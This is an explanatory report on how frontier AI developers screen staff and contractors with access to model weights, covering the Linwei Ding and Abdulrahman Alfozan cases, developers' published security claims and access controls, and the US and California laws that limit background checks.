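# Vetting of AI Lab Staff and Contractors: What Outsiders Can Verify and What Stands in the Way

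## What is staff vetting, and why would an outsider want to check it?

Staff vetting is how an organisation decides whether to trust someone with access to something it wants to protect. It begins with screening, which means collecting facts about the person, such as their identity, criminal record, past jobs and education. Someone then judges the findings, which is called adjudication, and careful organisations continue to monitor the person for as long as they have access. Banks, hospitals and governments have long vetted their staff. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called AI labs or frontier developers, say they do too.

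Interest in those claims has grown because former officials now describe the labs as targets for spies. At a July 2026 hearing of the US House Intelligence Committee, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the same committee by Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, names three threats to the labs: hackers, insiders, and the copying of a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. It adds that lab employees travel, change jobs, publish, and work with contractors and cloud providers. Both men were asking the government to do more, and neither gave a count of insiders caught.

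### Model weights and the insider

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. To run the trained model, a computer needs the weights and a comparatively small amount of code, much of it standard. Whoever copies the weights therefore gets the result of the training without paying for it, and the developer cannot get the copy back. The developer's account bans, usage checks and filters run on its own servers, so they don't apply to the copy. With some further training, a thief can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

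A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

An outside hacker has to break into the company's network, obtain the credentials of someone with the right permissions, find where the model weights are stored, and transfer terabytes out through connections that a security team monitors. An insider can skip most of these steps. An engineer who administers the servers has a valid account, knows the storage layout and moves such files as part of the job, so a theft can look like ordinary work. Weight-access staff are the employees and contractors, like this engineer, whose role lets them copy, move or administer weights. More people can usually access other secrets, such as chip designs, source code and business plans.

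A stolen model would largely harm people other than the developer, which is one reason for outsiders to care how the developer picks its staff. An outside reviewer, meaning an auditor, regulator, customer, evaluator or researcher who checks a developer's claims, learns little from a clean public record. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) said that public companies often stay silent about trade-secret theft because disclosure hurts their valuation or invites questions about management. He added that US accounting rules require a company to disclose a possible loss only if it is probable and the company can estimate it, and that the value of a secret in a competitor's hands seldom meets that test. Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, was arguing for a law that would pay companies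 to come forward, so he had reason to stress the problem. But the incentives he described are clear, and they mean that a lab with no reported insider theft may have good vetting, good luck or thefts it hasn't disclosed.

### The stages of vetting

Vetting starts with an identity check. The employer inspects a passport or similar document and collects former names and past addresses. Later searches depend on these details because courts file their records by name and place. If a former surname or county of residence is left out, the searches will miss any records filed under it.

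The next step is to check records, and most employers do this by buying a background report from a screening vendor. The vendor looks for criminal convictions and asks universities and former employers to confirm degrees, job titles and dates. These reports can miss a record or attach a stranger's record to the candidate. A reference from a former manager may reveal things that aren't in any registry, such as that the candidate ignored security rules or left after a dispute, but candidates usually pick their own referees.

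Foreign ties are harder to check. The concern is a relationship that might conflict with the employer's interests, such as a post at a company abroad, a payment, or a promise to a government. An employer learns of these mainly from what the candidate declares and from public sources. Lyons told the Senate that no law obliges foreign entities to disclose state backing or participation in government talent programmes, which pay scientists and engineers to bring expertise to the sponsoring country. In his example, a technology company has no way to know that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. That is a little too strong, since some recruits leave public traces, but a private employer has no bank or tax records to consult. Nationality is separate from foreign ties, since a citizen can have a hidden paymaster abroad and a foreign national can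 have none.

Adjudication is the decision to grant, limit or refuse access based on the findings. An old conviction for drunk driving and an undeclared directorship at a competitor are both findings, but a sensible adjudicator treats them very differently for someone who will administer model weights. Sound decisions need criteria set before the candidate is considered, a person with the authority to overrule the hiring manager, and a written reason.

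Monitoring covers what happens afterwards. The employer can log who opens and copies which files, keep door and camera records, repeat the record searches, and require staff to declare outside work. Feith's list of what lab security must address is mostly of this sort: privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations, and unusual activity. A new fact from monitoring requires a new decision, so adjudication may happen several times in one career.

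### Four things to check

A reviewer who asks whether a lab's vetting is "good" has in fact asked about four separate matters.

Coverage is the share of people with access to the model weights who have been screened. The hard part is listing everyone with access, including contractors, system administrators and data centre staff. Suppose 500 people have access, 400 of them employees, and the developer screens every employee but nobody else. It can truthfully announce that it screens all its employees, although its coverage is 80 per cent.

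Vetting varies in depth, meaning what the screeners look for. One company may search seven years of criminal records in the counties where a person has lived. Another may also verify every job, look for directorships abroad and ask about outside income. Both will say that they run background checks, so an outsider can't judge the depth from that statement alone.

Accuracy is whether the findings were right. A reviewer could test it by repeating a sample of checks from original records and counting the convictions the vendor missed and those it attributed to the wrong person.

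Checking adjudication means asking whether the company's decisions were sound given what the screening found. The informative files are those where screening found something. If a company has screened thousands of people and never refused or restricted anyone, a reviewer would want to know whether the screening found nothing of concern or nobody read the reports.

The same questions apply to monitoring (whose activity the company logs, which activity, whether the alerts are correct, and what it does about them). A lab that does well on one question may do poorly on another. For example, it could screen everyone accurately but only for criminal convictions, and so never ask about an outside job that would have mattered.

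Two recent US prosecutions illustrate these distinctions. Neither concerns the theft of model weights. Both men came to their employers' attention, so we cannot use the cases to estimate how often insiders go unnoticed.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. He became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. His job gave him access to confidential material on the data centres where Google trains large models. In May 2022 he began uploading files to a personal cloud account, and he continued for about a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors at trial put the total at more than 500 files, and NDTV Profit mentions more than 2,000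 pages. The files covered Google's own AI chips, a networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

Over the same period, Ding was also pursuing work outside Google. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of Zhisuan's documents cited experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme. Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company, and that an intern scanned his Google badge while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports, citing the indictment, that Ding resigned on December 26, 2023, and that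 three days later Google learned he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Lyons and Feith both cite the espionage verdict, but a federal judge threw it out on August 20, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence insufficient to prove that Ding, in the months of the copying, knew or intended that his acts would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer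 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Before hiring Ding, Google could have confirmed his degree and earlier jobs and searched for a criminal record. A deeper or more accurate check would not have helped, because the earliest act that prosecutors described came almost three years after he joined, and Zhisuan did not yet exist in 2019. The signs arose later, when he copied files in bulk to a private account and held posts at other firms, and someone used his badge in California while he was in China. Anyone relying on the badge log alone would have thought he was in California. A second criminal-record search in 2023 would probably have found nothing. A search of Chinese business sources would have been more likely to find something because Ding, as Lyons stressed, pitched openly to investors.

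Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were available to a broad range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about the access, Google needed to vet and watch far more people than the teams that wrote the files.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

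The second case is still open. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on or about September 30, 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. On October 9, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer and Saudi national, and charged him with using a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations are unproven.

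Alfozan studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a master's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, and was a founding engineer at Nash, a logistics start-up. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reports that he became a US permanent resident in 2020 and that OpenAI hired him in July 2025. It also reports, citing his LinkedIn profile, that he spent five years as an engineer at Meta. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) cites the same profile but lists Meta among his internships. A screening vendor would resolve the discrepancy by asking Meta rather than relying on the profile.

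His public ties include a listing as venture partner at RAED Ventures, a venture capital firm in Riyadh. The Los Angeles Times found that he joined at around the time a Saudi prince became a partner there. On a podcast, he spoke of gaining expertise in the United States before eventually going home. None of this is unlawful, or odd for an engineer who works abroad, and his nationality is not evidence of anything. US export rules, which limit what companies may show to foreign persons, do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. The narrower questions for a reviewer are whether OpenAI knew of the RAED position and whether anyone decided if it conflicted with his job. The published accounts do not answer either question. They also do not give the date of the appointment, so it is unclear whether a check in July 2025 would have found it.

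His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character". He said that Alfozan had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia in advance and that the charge concerns recording, not work as a foreign agent, and he urged people not to assume anything from Alfozan's nationality. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said that it had, at that time, "no indications" of his "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". This was the company's own finding, from the early weeks of an investigation.

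Prosecutors have since said that they found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. In November they also told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later a prosecutor said that there was trade-secret material on the engineer's computer, which seems at odds with the earlier statement. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered the engineer's release on November 24 on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as January 20, 2027, but the defence plans to ask for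 a delay.

A pre-hire check could have confirmed Alfozan's degrees, jobs and residence status, and perhaps turned up the RAED listing. Everything in the charge happened later, inside the building. Staff found the recorder during a routine sweep, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times. Corridor cameras had filmed Alfozan near a room he wasn't authorized to use. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one in early October, which prosecutors say filmed him checking behind the television.

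Prosecutors also cite questions he asked an internal AI tool about where the leadership met and about a visit by Saudi communications ministry officials on September 9. Taken alone, these questions are ambiguous, because the Saudi minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted that month, and a host might well ask about his guests. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the questions raised an alert before the recorder was found. Some of the alleged evidence was outside the scope of ordinary workplace monitoring: prompts about audio capture and encryption from a chatbot account linked to his wife, and more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop.

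## What do AI developers say about how they vet their people?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company guards against insiders in one row of a table of security measures, which begins, "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training." The rest of the row covers monitoring for unusual activity and the closed environments in which OpenAI runs its models. OpenAI does not explain what the screening consists of, who carries it out, whether it happens before a person gets access, or how often it is repeated.

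When other developers write about protecting model weights, they mostly describe who may open the files and say much less about how they chose those people.

### The rules behind the statements

OpenAI (2026) released the framework on May 28 and presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. That act requires each large frontier developer to write a framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

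METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and prints parts of the law next to them. Under the law, a developer's framework must describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised change or transfer "by internal or external parties". The developer therefore has to address insiders, but this requirement doesn't mention screening, and a description of access controls could satisfy it. Companies must also comply with whatever they publish, which gives them a reason to keep the wording general, because "screened" is easier to comply with than a list of checks and deadlines.

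The European counterpart is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign to show how they meet the EU's AI Act. In Commitment 6 of its safety and security chapter, which is backed by more detailed measures, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, so that the risks from theft and unauthorised access stay acceptable. OpenAI calls its published framework the "publicly available summary" of a Safety and Security Framework that it maintains for the Code. Readers can't tell whether the full framework says more about screening than the one sentence in the summary.

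New York has also passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, but OpenAI's framework lists only the Californian and European rules as ones it is meant to satisfy.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its California framework, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In the accompanying post, Anthropic said the framework covers how it protects model weights. It also argued for a federal law that would explicitly prohibit labs from lying about complying with their own frameworks. Under such a law, the exact wording of a framework's statements about staff screening would matter much more.

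### Which insiders the developers have in mind

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes "basic insiders" among the attackers that the security measures in this set should stop, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working under a state's control.

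Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access, though the word suggests skill or foreign backing. A basic insider has no access, standing or temporary, to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. By this definition, an ordinary server administrator counts as sophisticated, and the 2025 standard left out the risk from staff with access to model weights, whose vetting matters most.

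Anthropic had recently widened the exclusion. Until May 14, 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets these levels, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic may still have some defences against a risk that its standard excludes. The company listed the coercion of employees among the attacks it had considered, its rules on access to weights apply to the people it excluded, and it committed to stronger insider protections at higher levels. It also rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the 2025 definitions, which applied when Opus 4 launched, may no longer be current.

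Other developers claim broader protection against insiders but define the term less clearly. According to METR's extracts, Microsoft promises that models it rates as high-risk will have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". The passage does not distinguish insiders who have access to the weights from those who don't. In the security controls appendix of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI says it aims to protect against "external and internal adversaries", also without a definition. The only "vetting" the appendix mentions is of outside suppliers and software libraries.

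In its framework of June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) commits to keeping a written "Security Goal", reviewed at least once a year, that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and state-sponsored attackers. This is a broader aim than in an earlier xAI policy, quoted by METR, which claimed only that the company's security would stop "a motivated non-state actor". The framework's only description of staff measures is the phrase "personnel safeguards", in a list that also includes encryption and access restrictions.

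### Controls on access

Developers write in far more detail about controlling access than about screening staff. In July 2023 Anthropic recommended that nobody have standing access to critical systems, and that each person instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. By 2025 it had automated this for its own model weights. An employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

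This rule makes vetting less critical because a dishonest employee can no longer act alone. The employee has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and the request leaves a record. But the rule cannot replace vetting, since the approver may be a busy teammate who sees twenty such requests a week and approves them all. It also covers only the weights, so it would not have applied to the chip and software documents that Linwei Ding took from Google.

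Anthropic has also begun to cap how fast data can leave the environments where it keeps weights. At a hypothetical cap of 10 megabytes a second, the two-terabyte model described earlier would take more than two days to copy out, which would give a security team time to notice. The cap works equally well against hackers and employees, but it does little to protect a secret that fits in a short document.

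The policies that METR quotes from four other developers are similar. Amazon requires engineers and data scientists to belong to the right "Critical Permission Groups" and to log in with hardware tokens from company-managed devices. Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. Meta reserves models with the highest risk rating for "a small number of experts". Google DeepMind ties its models' capabilities to numbered security levels based on a scale from the RAND research institute. For full automation of its own AI research, it recommends a level that it says the whole field must adopt together.

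The extracts don't cover how a person gets into one of Amazon's permission groups or how large Meta's small number is, both of which a reviewer interested in vetting would want to know. They also don't mention background checks, though a company may describe its hiring checks elsewhere.

The industry's own summary has the same emphasis. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) listed layered defences, internal reviews, simulated attacks, access controls and continuous monitoring as important security controls for frontier AI. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His list does not include staff screening, but the hearing was mainly about AI-assisted hacking and he did not claim the list was complete.

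### Statements that do concern screening

Anthropic came closer to the subject in October 2024, when it published a plan for future safeguards. The plan included "multiple clearance levels" for employees (internal grades of access, not government clearances) and a "structured insider threat program" to encourage staff to report risks. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. When it activated the protections seven months later, it described a selection of more than 100 new controls and mentioned neither item by name. It said that outside companies hosting its models must have "insider threat protections" but didn't specify any.

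A copy of an *xAI Trust Statement* contains a more definite claim: "All data center staff undergo comprehensive background checks". The copy is on a website that does not belong to xAI, and without xAI's own page and a date, the claim is only a lead to follow up.

The table compares the developers' claims, and its last column refers to audits of a company's security in general. The two kinds that recur are SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests a service company's stated controls over a period, and ISO 27001 certification, which confirms that a company manages information security according to an international standard. Whether either one covers staff screening depends on what the auditors tested.

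| Developer | Document and date | Claim about staff | Who it covers | Depth, standard or number | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "Screened", trained, monitored for unusual activity | Employees and contractors | None for screening | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for security in general |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Access limited to what the job requires | Employees | None for screening | Promises independent security audits |
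| Anthropic | Level 3 report, May 2025 | A second person approves access to weights | Any employee who needs the weights | Security key, justification, time limit; none for screening | Outside audits of control design; SOC 2 and ISO 27001 |
| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, June 2026 | "Personnel safeguards" | No group named | A US government standard, NIST 800-171, for security in general | SOC 2 for security in general |
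| *xAI Trust Statement* | Third-party copy, no date | "Comprehensive background checks" | All data centre staff | None | None in the passage |
| Google DeepMind, in METR | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, extracts of December 2025 | Stronger security for more capable models | No group named | RAND security levels | None in the extract |
| Meta, in METR | Frontier AI Framework, same extracts | Few people may reach the riskiest models | "Experts" | No number | None in the extract |
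| Microsoft, in METR | Frontier Governance Framework, same extracts | Only certain teams reach top models' weights | Research, safety and security teams | No number | Outside attack tests "where appropriate" |
| Amazon, in METR | Frontier Model Safety Framework, same extracts | Permission groups and hardware tokens | Engineers and data scientists | None for screening | None in the extract |

### What people outside the official documents report

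According to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, the Financial Times reported as early as June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had begun to screen employees and prospective hires more strictly because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to obtain their technology. The newspaper cited people who worked directly with the companies. The venture capital firm Sequoia had also urged some of the companies it invests in to vet staff more. PYMNTS does not specify which checks the companies added. It notes concern about growing xenophobia in an industry that employs many people of Asian ancestry.

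If the report was right, Abdulrahman Alfozan went through the stricter process, since OpenAI hired him about a year later. The charge concerns things he allegedly did after he joined, so it would not mean the screening failed.

By July 2025 OpenAI was also limiting what its existing staff could see. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* relays another Financial Times report that OpenAI had put fingerprint readers around its offices and cut the number of employees with access to sensitive work. OpenAI called the practice "information tenting".

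Former employees describe looser security at OpenAI. In November 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters investigation based largely on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that some staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the people said it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the closed environments where researchers test new models.

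OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one excludes the model weights and some of its code. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job". In its published reply, OpenAI did not dispute that the shared repository was open to people who did not need much of its contents.

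The sources are anonymous and some of what they describe is past, so the restrictions of 2025 may have fixed part of it. They cannot have fixed everything, because in July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Reuters also reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that in August an OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

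None of this contradicts the claim that OpenAI screens its personnel, because the Reuters sources talked about access, not hiring checks. But the extent of access affects how many people the screening has to cover. A reviewer could concentrate on a short list of administrators if OpenAI's only secrets were its weights, but if hundreds of engineers can read how the models work, OpenAI needs to have screened all of them well. The Hacktron break-in also shows a limit to any vetting, since whoever takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access without passing a check.

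### Which claims could turn out to be false

Anthropic's two-person rule is the easiest to test because it specifies what must happen each time any employee needs the weights. A reviewer with the access logs could pick a month and check whether a second person approved every time someone opened the weights. One engineer with permanent access would violate the rule. Anthropic has admitted that its new controls have "exceptions and bypasses", which it is working to reduce, but it has not said how many there are or whether any affect this rule.

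OpenAI's sentence on screening is much harder to prove wrong. It covers employees and contractors, so a contractor who had access without any check would count against it. But OpenAI sets no minimum, so it could answer that looking at the contractor's passport counted as screening. The sentence also leaves out the word "all", although most readers will assume it. The *xAI Trust Statement* does say "all", so a single unchecked worker would disprove its sentence, if xAI stands by the text. The word "comprehensive" adds nothing that anyone could test.

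The remaining claims are even weaker. "Personnel safeguards" is too vague for any record to contradict, and Meta's "small number of experts" could describe almost any headcount. Microsoft promises to be protective against insider threats, but no security measure is perfect, so an insider theft would not necessarily break that promise.

Developers could make these statements testable with little effort. Anthropic has already published a comparable figure, that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles in May 2025, against its own target of 5 to 10 per cent. A developer could likewise publish the share of staff with access to model weights, including contractors, whom it has screened in the past five years, and list the checks. OpenAI could include this figure in the public summaries of security audit findings and key metrics that it promised in the *Preparedness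 Framework*, since the promise does not exclude figures on screening. It also undertakes to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to its newer framework, so outsiders may be able to see if the word "contractors" is removed from the sentence, provided that OpenAI considers the change material.

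## What may a US employer lawfully ask about a candidate?

California's frontier AI law lets each developer decide how to screen its staff, but older employment and privacy laws limit what the developer may ask a candidate and when, and require it to show the candidate certain information afterwards. Most of these laws prescribe a procedure, and few forbid a check altogether. Some apply only when an employer buys the information from a screening vendor. California's rules matter most because most frontier labs have their headquarters there (Khawam and Schnabel, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Just Security, 2026).

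A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. In late 2026 an engineer applies to a San Francisco lab for a job administering the servers that store its model weights. She has two convictions, one from 2016 for shoplifting and one from 2022 for logging in to a former employer's network without permission. Both resulted in fines.

### Before the offer

The lab can ask about her degree, previous jobs, technical skill and references. It can also ask whether she holds any other paid post or directorship, though it is legally safest to ask every candidate for the job the same question. It may not yet ask about her convictions. The California Legislature's *AB-1008 Employment discrimination* (2017), known as the Fair Chance Act, added section 12952 to the state's Government Code. That section bars employers with five or more employees from asking about or considering an applicant's conviction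 history before making a conditional offer.

San Francisco has a similar law, Article 49 of its Police Code, and employers in the city must comply with both, according to the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Fair Chance Ordinance* page. Because the lab reads an applicant's record after offering her the job, she knows that the record was the reason if the lab then withdraws the offer, and so would a court.

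Both laws make an exception where another law requires a criminal check. In a presentation for employers, the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement (2023) gave staff in financial services and insurance as an example. California's frontier AI law requires no such check, so an insurer may be freer to check a claims clerk's criminal record than a lab is to check that of an engineer who looks after its model weights.

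### Notice, consent and the report

Once the lab makes its conditional offer and hires a screening vendor, two statutes apply. The federal one is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers background reports of all kinds, not only credit reports. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, 15 U.S.C. § 1681b, the lab must tell the engineer, in a document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain a report on her, and she must authorise the report in writing. According to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, the federal appeals court for the western states has held that the lab may hand over this document with other hiring papers, as long as the disclosure is separate from them.

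The second statute, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), also requires the lab's notice to name the vendor, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, and summarise the engineer's right to inspect the vendor's file on her (California Civil Code section 1786.16). The lab must give her a box to tick if she wants a copy of the report. If she ticks it, the lab must send her the report within three business days of receiving it, whatever the report contains. The FCRA alone would require the lab to give her a copy only if it intended to act against her because of the report.

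Under California Civil Code section 1786.50, a vendor or employer that breaks these rules owes the candidate her actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus her legal costs. The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions.

California Civil Code section 1786.18 forbids background-check vendors to report convictions when more than seven years have passed since the disposition, release or parole. Federal law is looser. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the seven-year limit in the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers arrests and most other adverse items but not convictions. Proskauer's *Kemp v. Superior Court, 86 Cal. App. 5th 981 (2022)* (2023) describes a lawsuit that arose from this difference. In 2020 a vendor told an employer about an applicant's 2011 conviction, the employer withdrew its job offer, and the applicant sued the vendor for reporting a conviction that was too old.

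California's limit also covers "any other adverse information" more than seven years old, which may matter more than the rule on crimes for a job with access to model weights. If an employer had dismissed the engineer in 2018 for copying source code to a private drive, the vendor could not report this, although the lab could still learn of it by calling the former manager itself. The vendor could include it only if a government regulator explicitly required the lab to check for such records.

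Some rules make reports more reliable. The vendor must verify any court record within the 30 days before delivering the report. If a neighbour or acquaintance tells the vendor something damaging, the vendor must try to confirm it with a second person who has independent and direct knowledge, unless the first person is the best possible source.

### From the report to the final decision

The report does show the 2022 conviction. Before refusing the engineer because of it, the lab has to assess her case individually and decide whether the conviction has "a direct and adverse relationship with the specific duties of the job". Section 12952 requires the lab to consider the nature and gravity of the offence, the time since the offence and the end of the sentence, and the nature of the job. She misused a login four years ago, and the job would give her powerful logins, so the lab has a good case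 for refusing her. A shoplifting conviction would have been harder to connect with running servers.

If the lab still intends to reject her, it must send a preliminary notice that identifies the conviction, includes a copy of the report and explains how she can respond. She then has at least five business days to show that the report is wrong or to offer evidence of rehabilitation. If she tells the lab in writing that the report is inaccurate and that she is gathering evidence, she gets five more. The lab must consider what she submits. If it still rejects her, it must notify her again and tell her that she can complain to the state. San Francisco's *Fair Chance Ordinance* poster, from the city's Office of Labor Standards Enforcement, gives applicants seven days to reply. This process adds perhaps two weeks, during which the lab doesn't give her access.

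The city also lets employers consider only convictions directly related to the job, according to its poster. An older version from the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement (2019) lists seven kinds of record that employers may never consider, including juvenile convictions, convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime, and convictions more than seven years old unless the job involves children, the elderly or dependent adults. The city amended the ordinance in July 2026, effective August 10, so employers should check these details against the current text.

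Whether a lab may use the shoplifting conviction depends on where the lab is and who does the searching. The city's seven-year rule would bar the San Francisco lab from using it even if the lab searched the court files itself. A Mountain View lab that searched the files itself could weigh the conviction, because the state's seven-year limit applies to vendors and the Fair Chance Act sets no limit on a conviction's age.

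State law also excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction, participation in diversion programmes (which let a defendant avoid a conviction), and convictions that a court has sealed, dismissed or expunged. A 2026 bill analysis from the California Legislature also lists pardoned convictions. An employer may consider a pending charge if the applicant is out on bail awaiting trial. Two 2026 bills that would have changed California's rules on criminal history have stalled. LegiScan's *CA AB2095* (2026) shows one on the inactive file since May 28, and LegiScan's *CA AB2064* (2026) shows the other held in committee since May 14.

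The notices must be in writing, but the Fair Chance Act lets the employer choose whether to write down its assessment. An outside reviewer could therefore find proof that the lab followed every step but no record of why it decided as it did. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) extends the time employers must keep personnel records from two years to four. The duty covers selection criteria and the data that go into or come out of automated screening tools. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf also counts as an employer.

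### Credit reports, lie detectors and private accounts

Government investigators who vet people for classified work look at debts, use lie detectors and ask about health. A private lab can do much less of this.

A credit report can reveal debts that make someone easier to bribe. California allows employers to use credit reports for only eight kinds of job, and the notice to the candidate must identify which one applies, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*. One of the eight covers access to trade secrets, and a job with access to model weights should qualify. The lab may also have to follow the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) for the same report, since the California Supreme Court held in *Connor v. First Student* (2018) that ICRAA and the state's credit-reporting act can apply together.

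Federal law bars most private employers from asking a candidate to take a lie-detector test. Under strict conditions, an employer may ask a current employee to take one while investigating a specific theft. A national-security exception lets the federal government test the staff of certain defence and intelligence contractors, but it does not let the contractors run the tests.

A lab may ask medical questions only after making an offer, and only if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Vendors may not include medical information in a report unless it is relevant to the job and the candidate has given specific written consent. The lab can read whatever a candidate has made public on social media, but it may not ask for the password to her personal account or ask her to open the account in front of an interviewer.

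California employers may not control or direct their employees' political activities, so asking a candidate about party membership is riskier than asking about paid work for a foreign government. Separate rules cover questions about citizenship and national origin.

Off-duty cannabis use is one of the few subjects on which California makes an exception for national security. The state's protection for cannabis users does not cover jobs that involve a federal background investigation or a security clearance, according to slides from its Civil Rights Department published by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

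| Limit | Where to find it | What lifts it | National-security exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, consent, and a copy before refusal, for bought reports | FCRA, 15 U.S.C. § 1681b(b) | Nothing that covers this job | Federal agencies only |
| Notice, consent, and a copy on request, for bought reports | ICRAA, Civil Code § 1786.16 | Suspicion of misconduct | None |
| Old records in bought reports | ICRAA, Civil Code § 1786.18 | A regulator's explicit requirement | None |
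| Conviction history before an offer | Government Code § 12952 | A law that requires the check | None of its own |
| Credit reports | Labor Code § 1024.5 | Eight kinds of job, including those with trade secrets | None for private employers |
| Lie-detector tests | 29 U.S.C. §§ 2002 and 2006 | Investigation of a specific loss | Government tests of some contractors' staff |
| Medical questions | 42 U.S.C. § 12112(d) | An offer, and the same questions for all | None |
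| Private social-media accounts | Labor Code § 980 | Investigation of misconduct | None |
| Political activity | Labor Code §§ 1101 and 1102 | Nothing | None |
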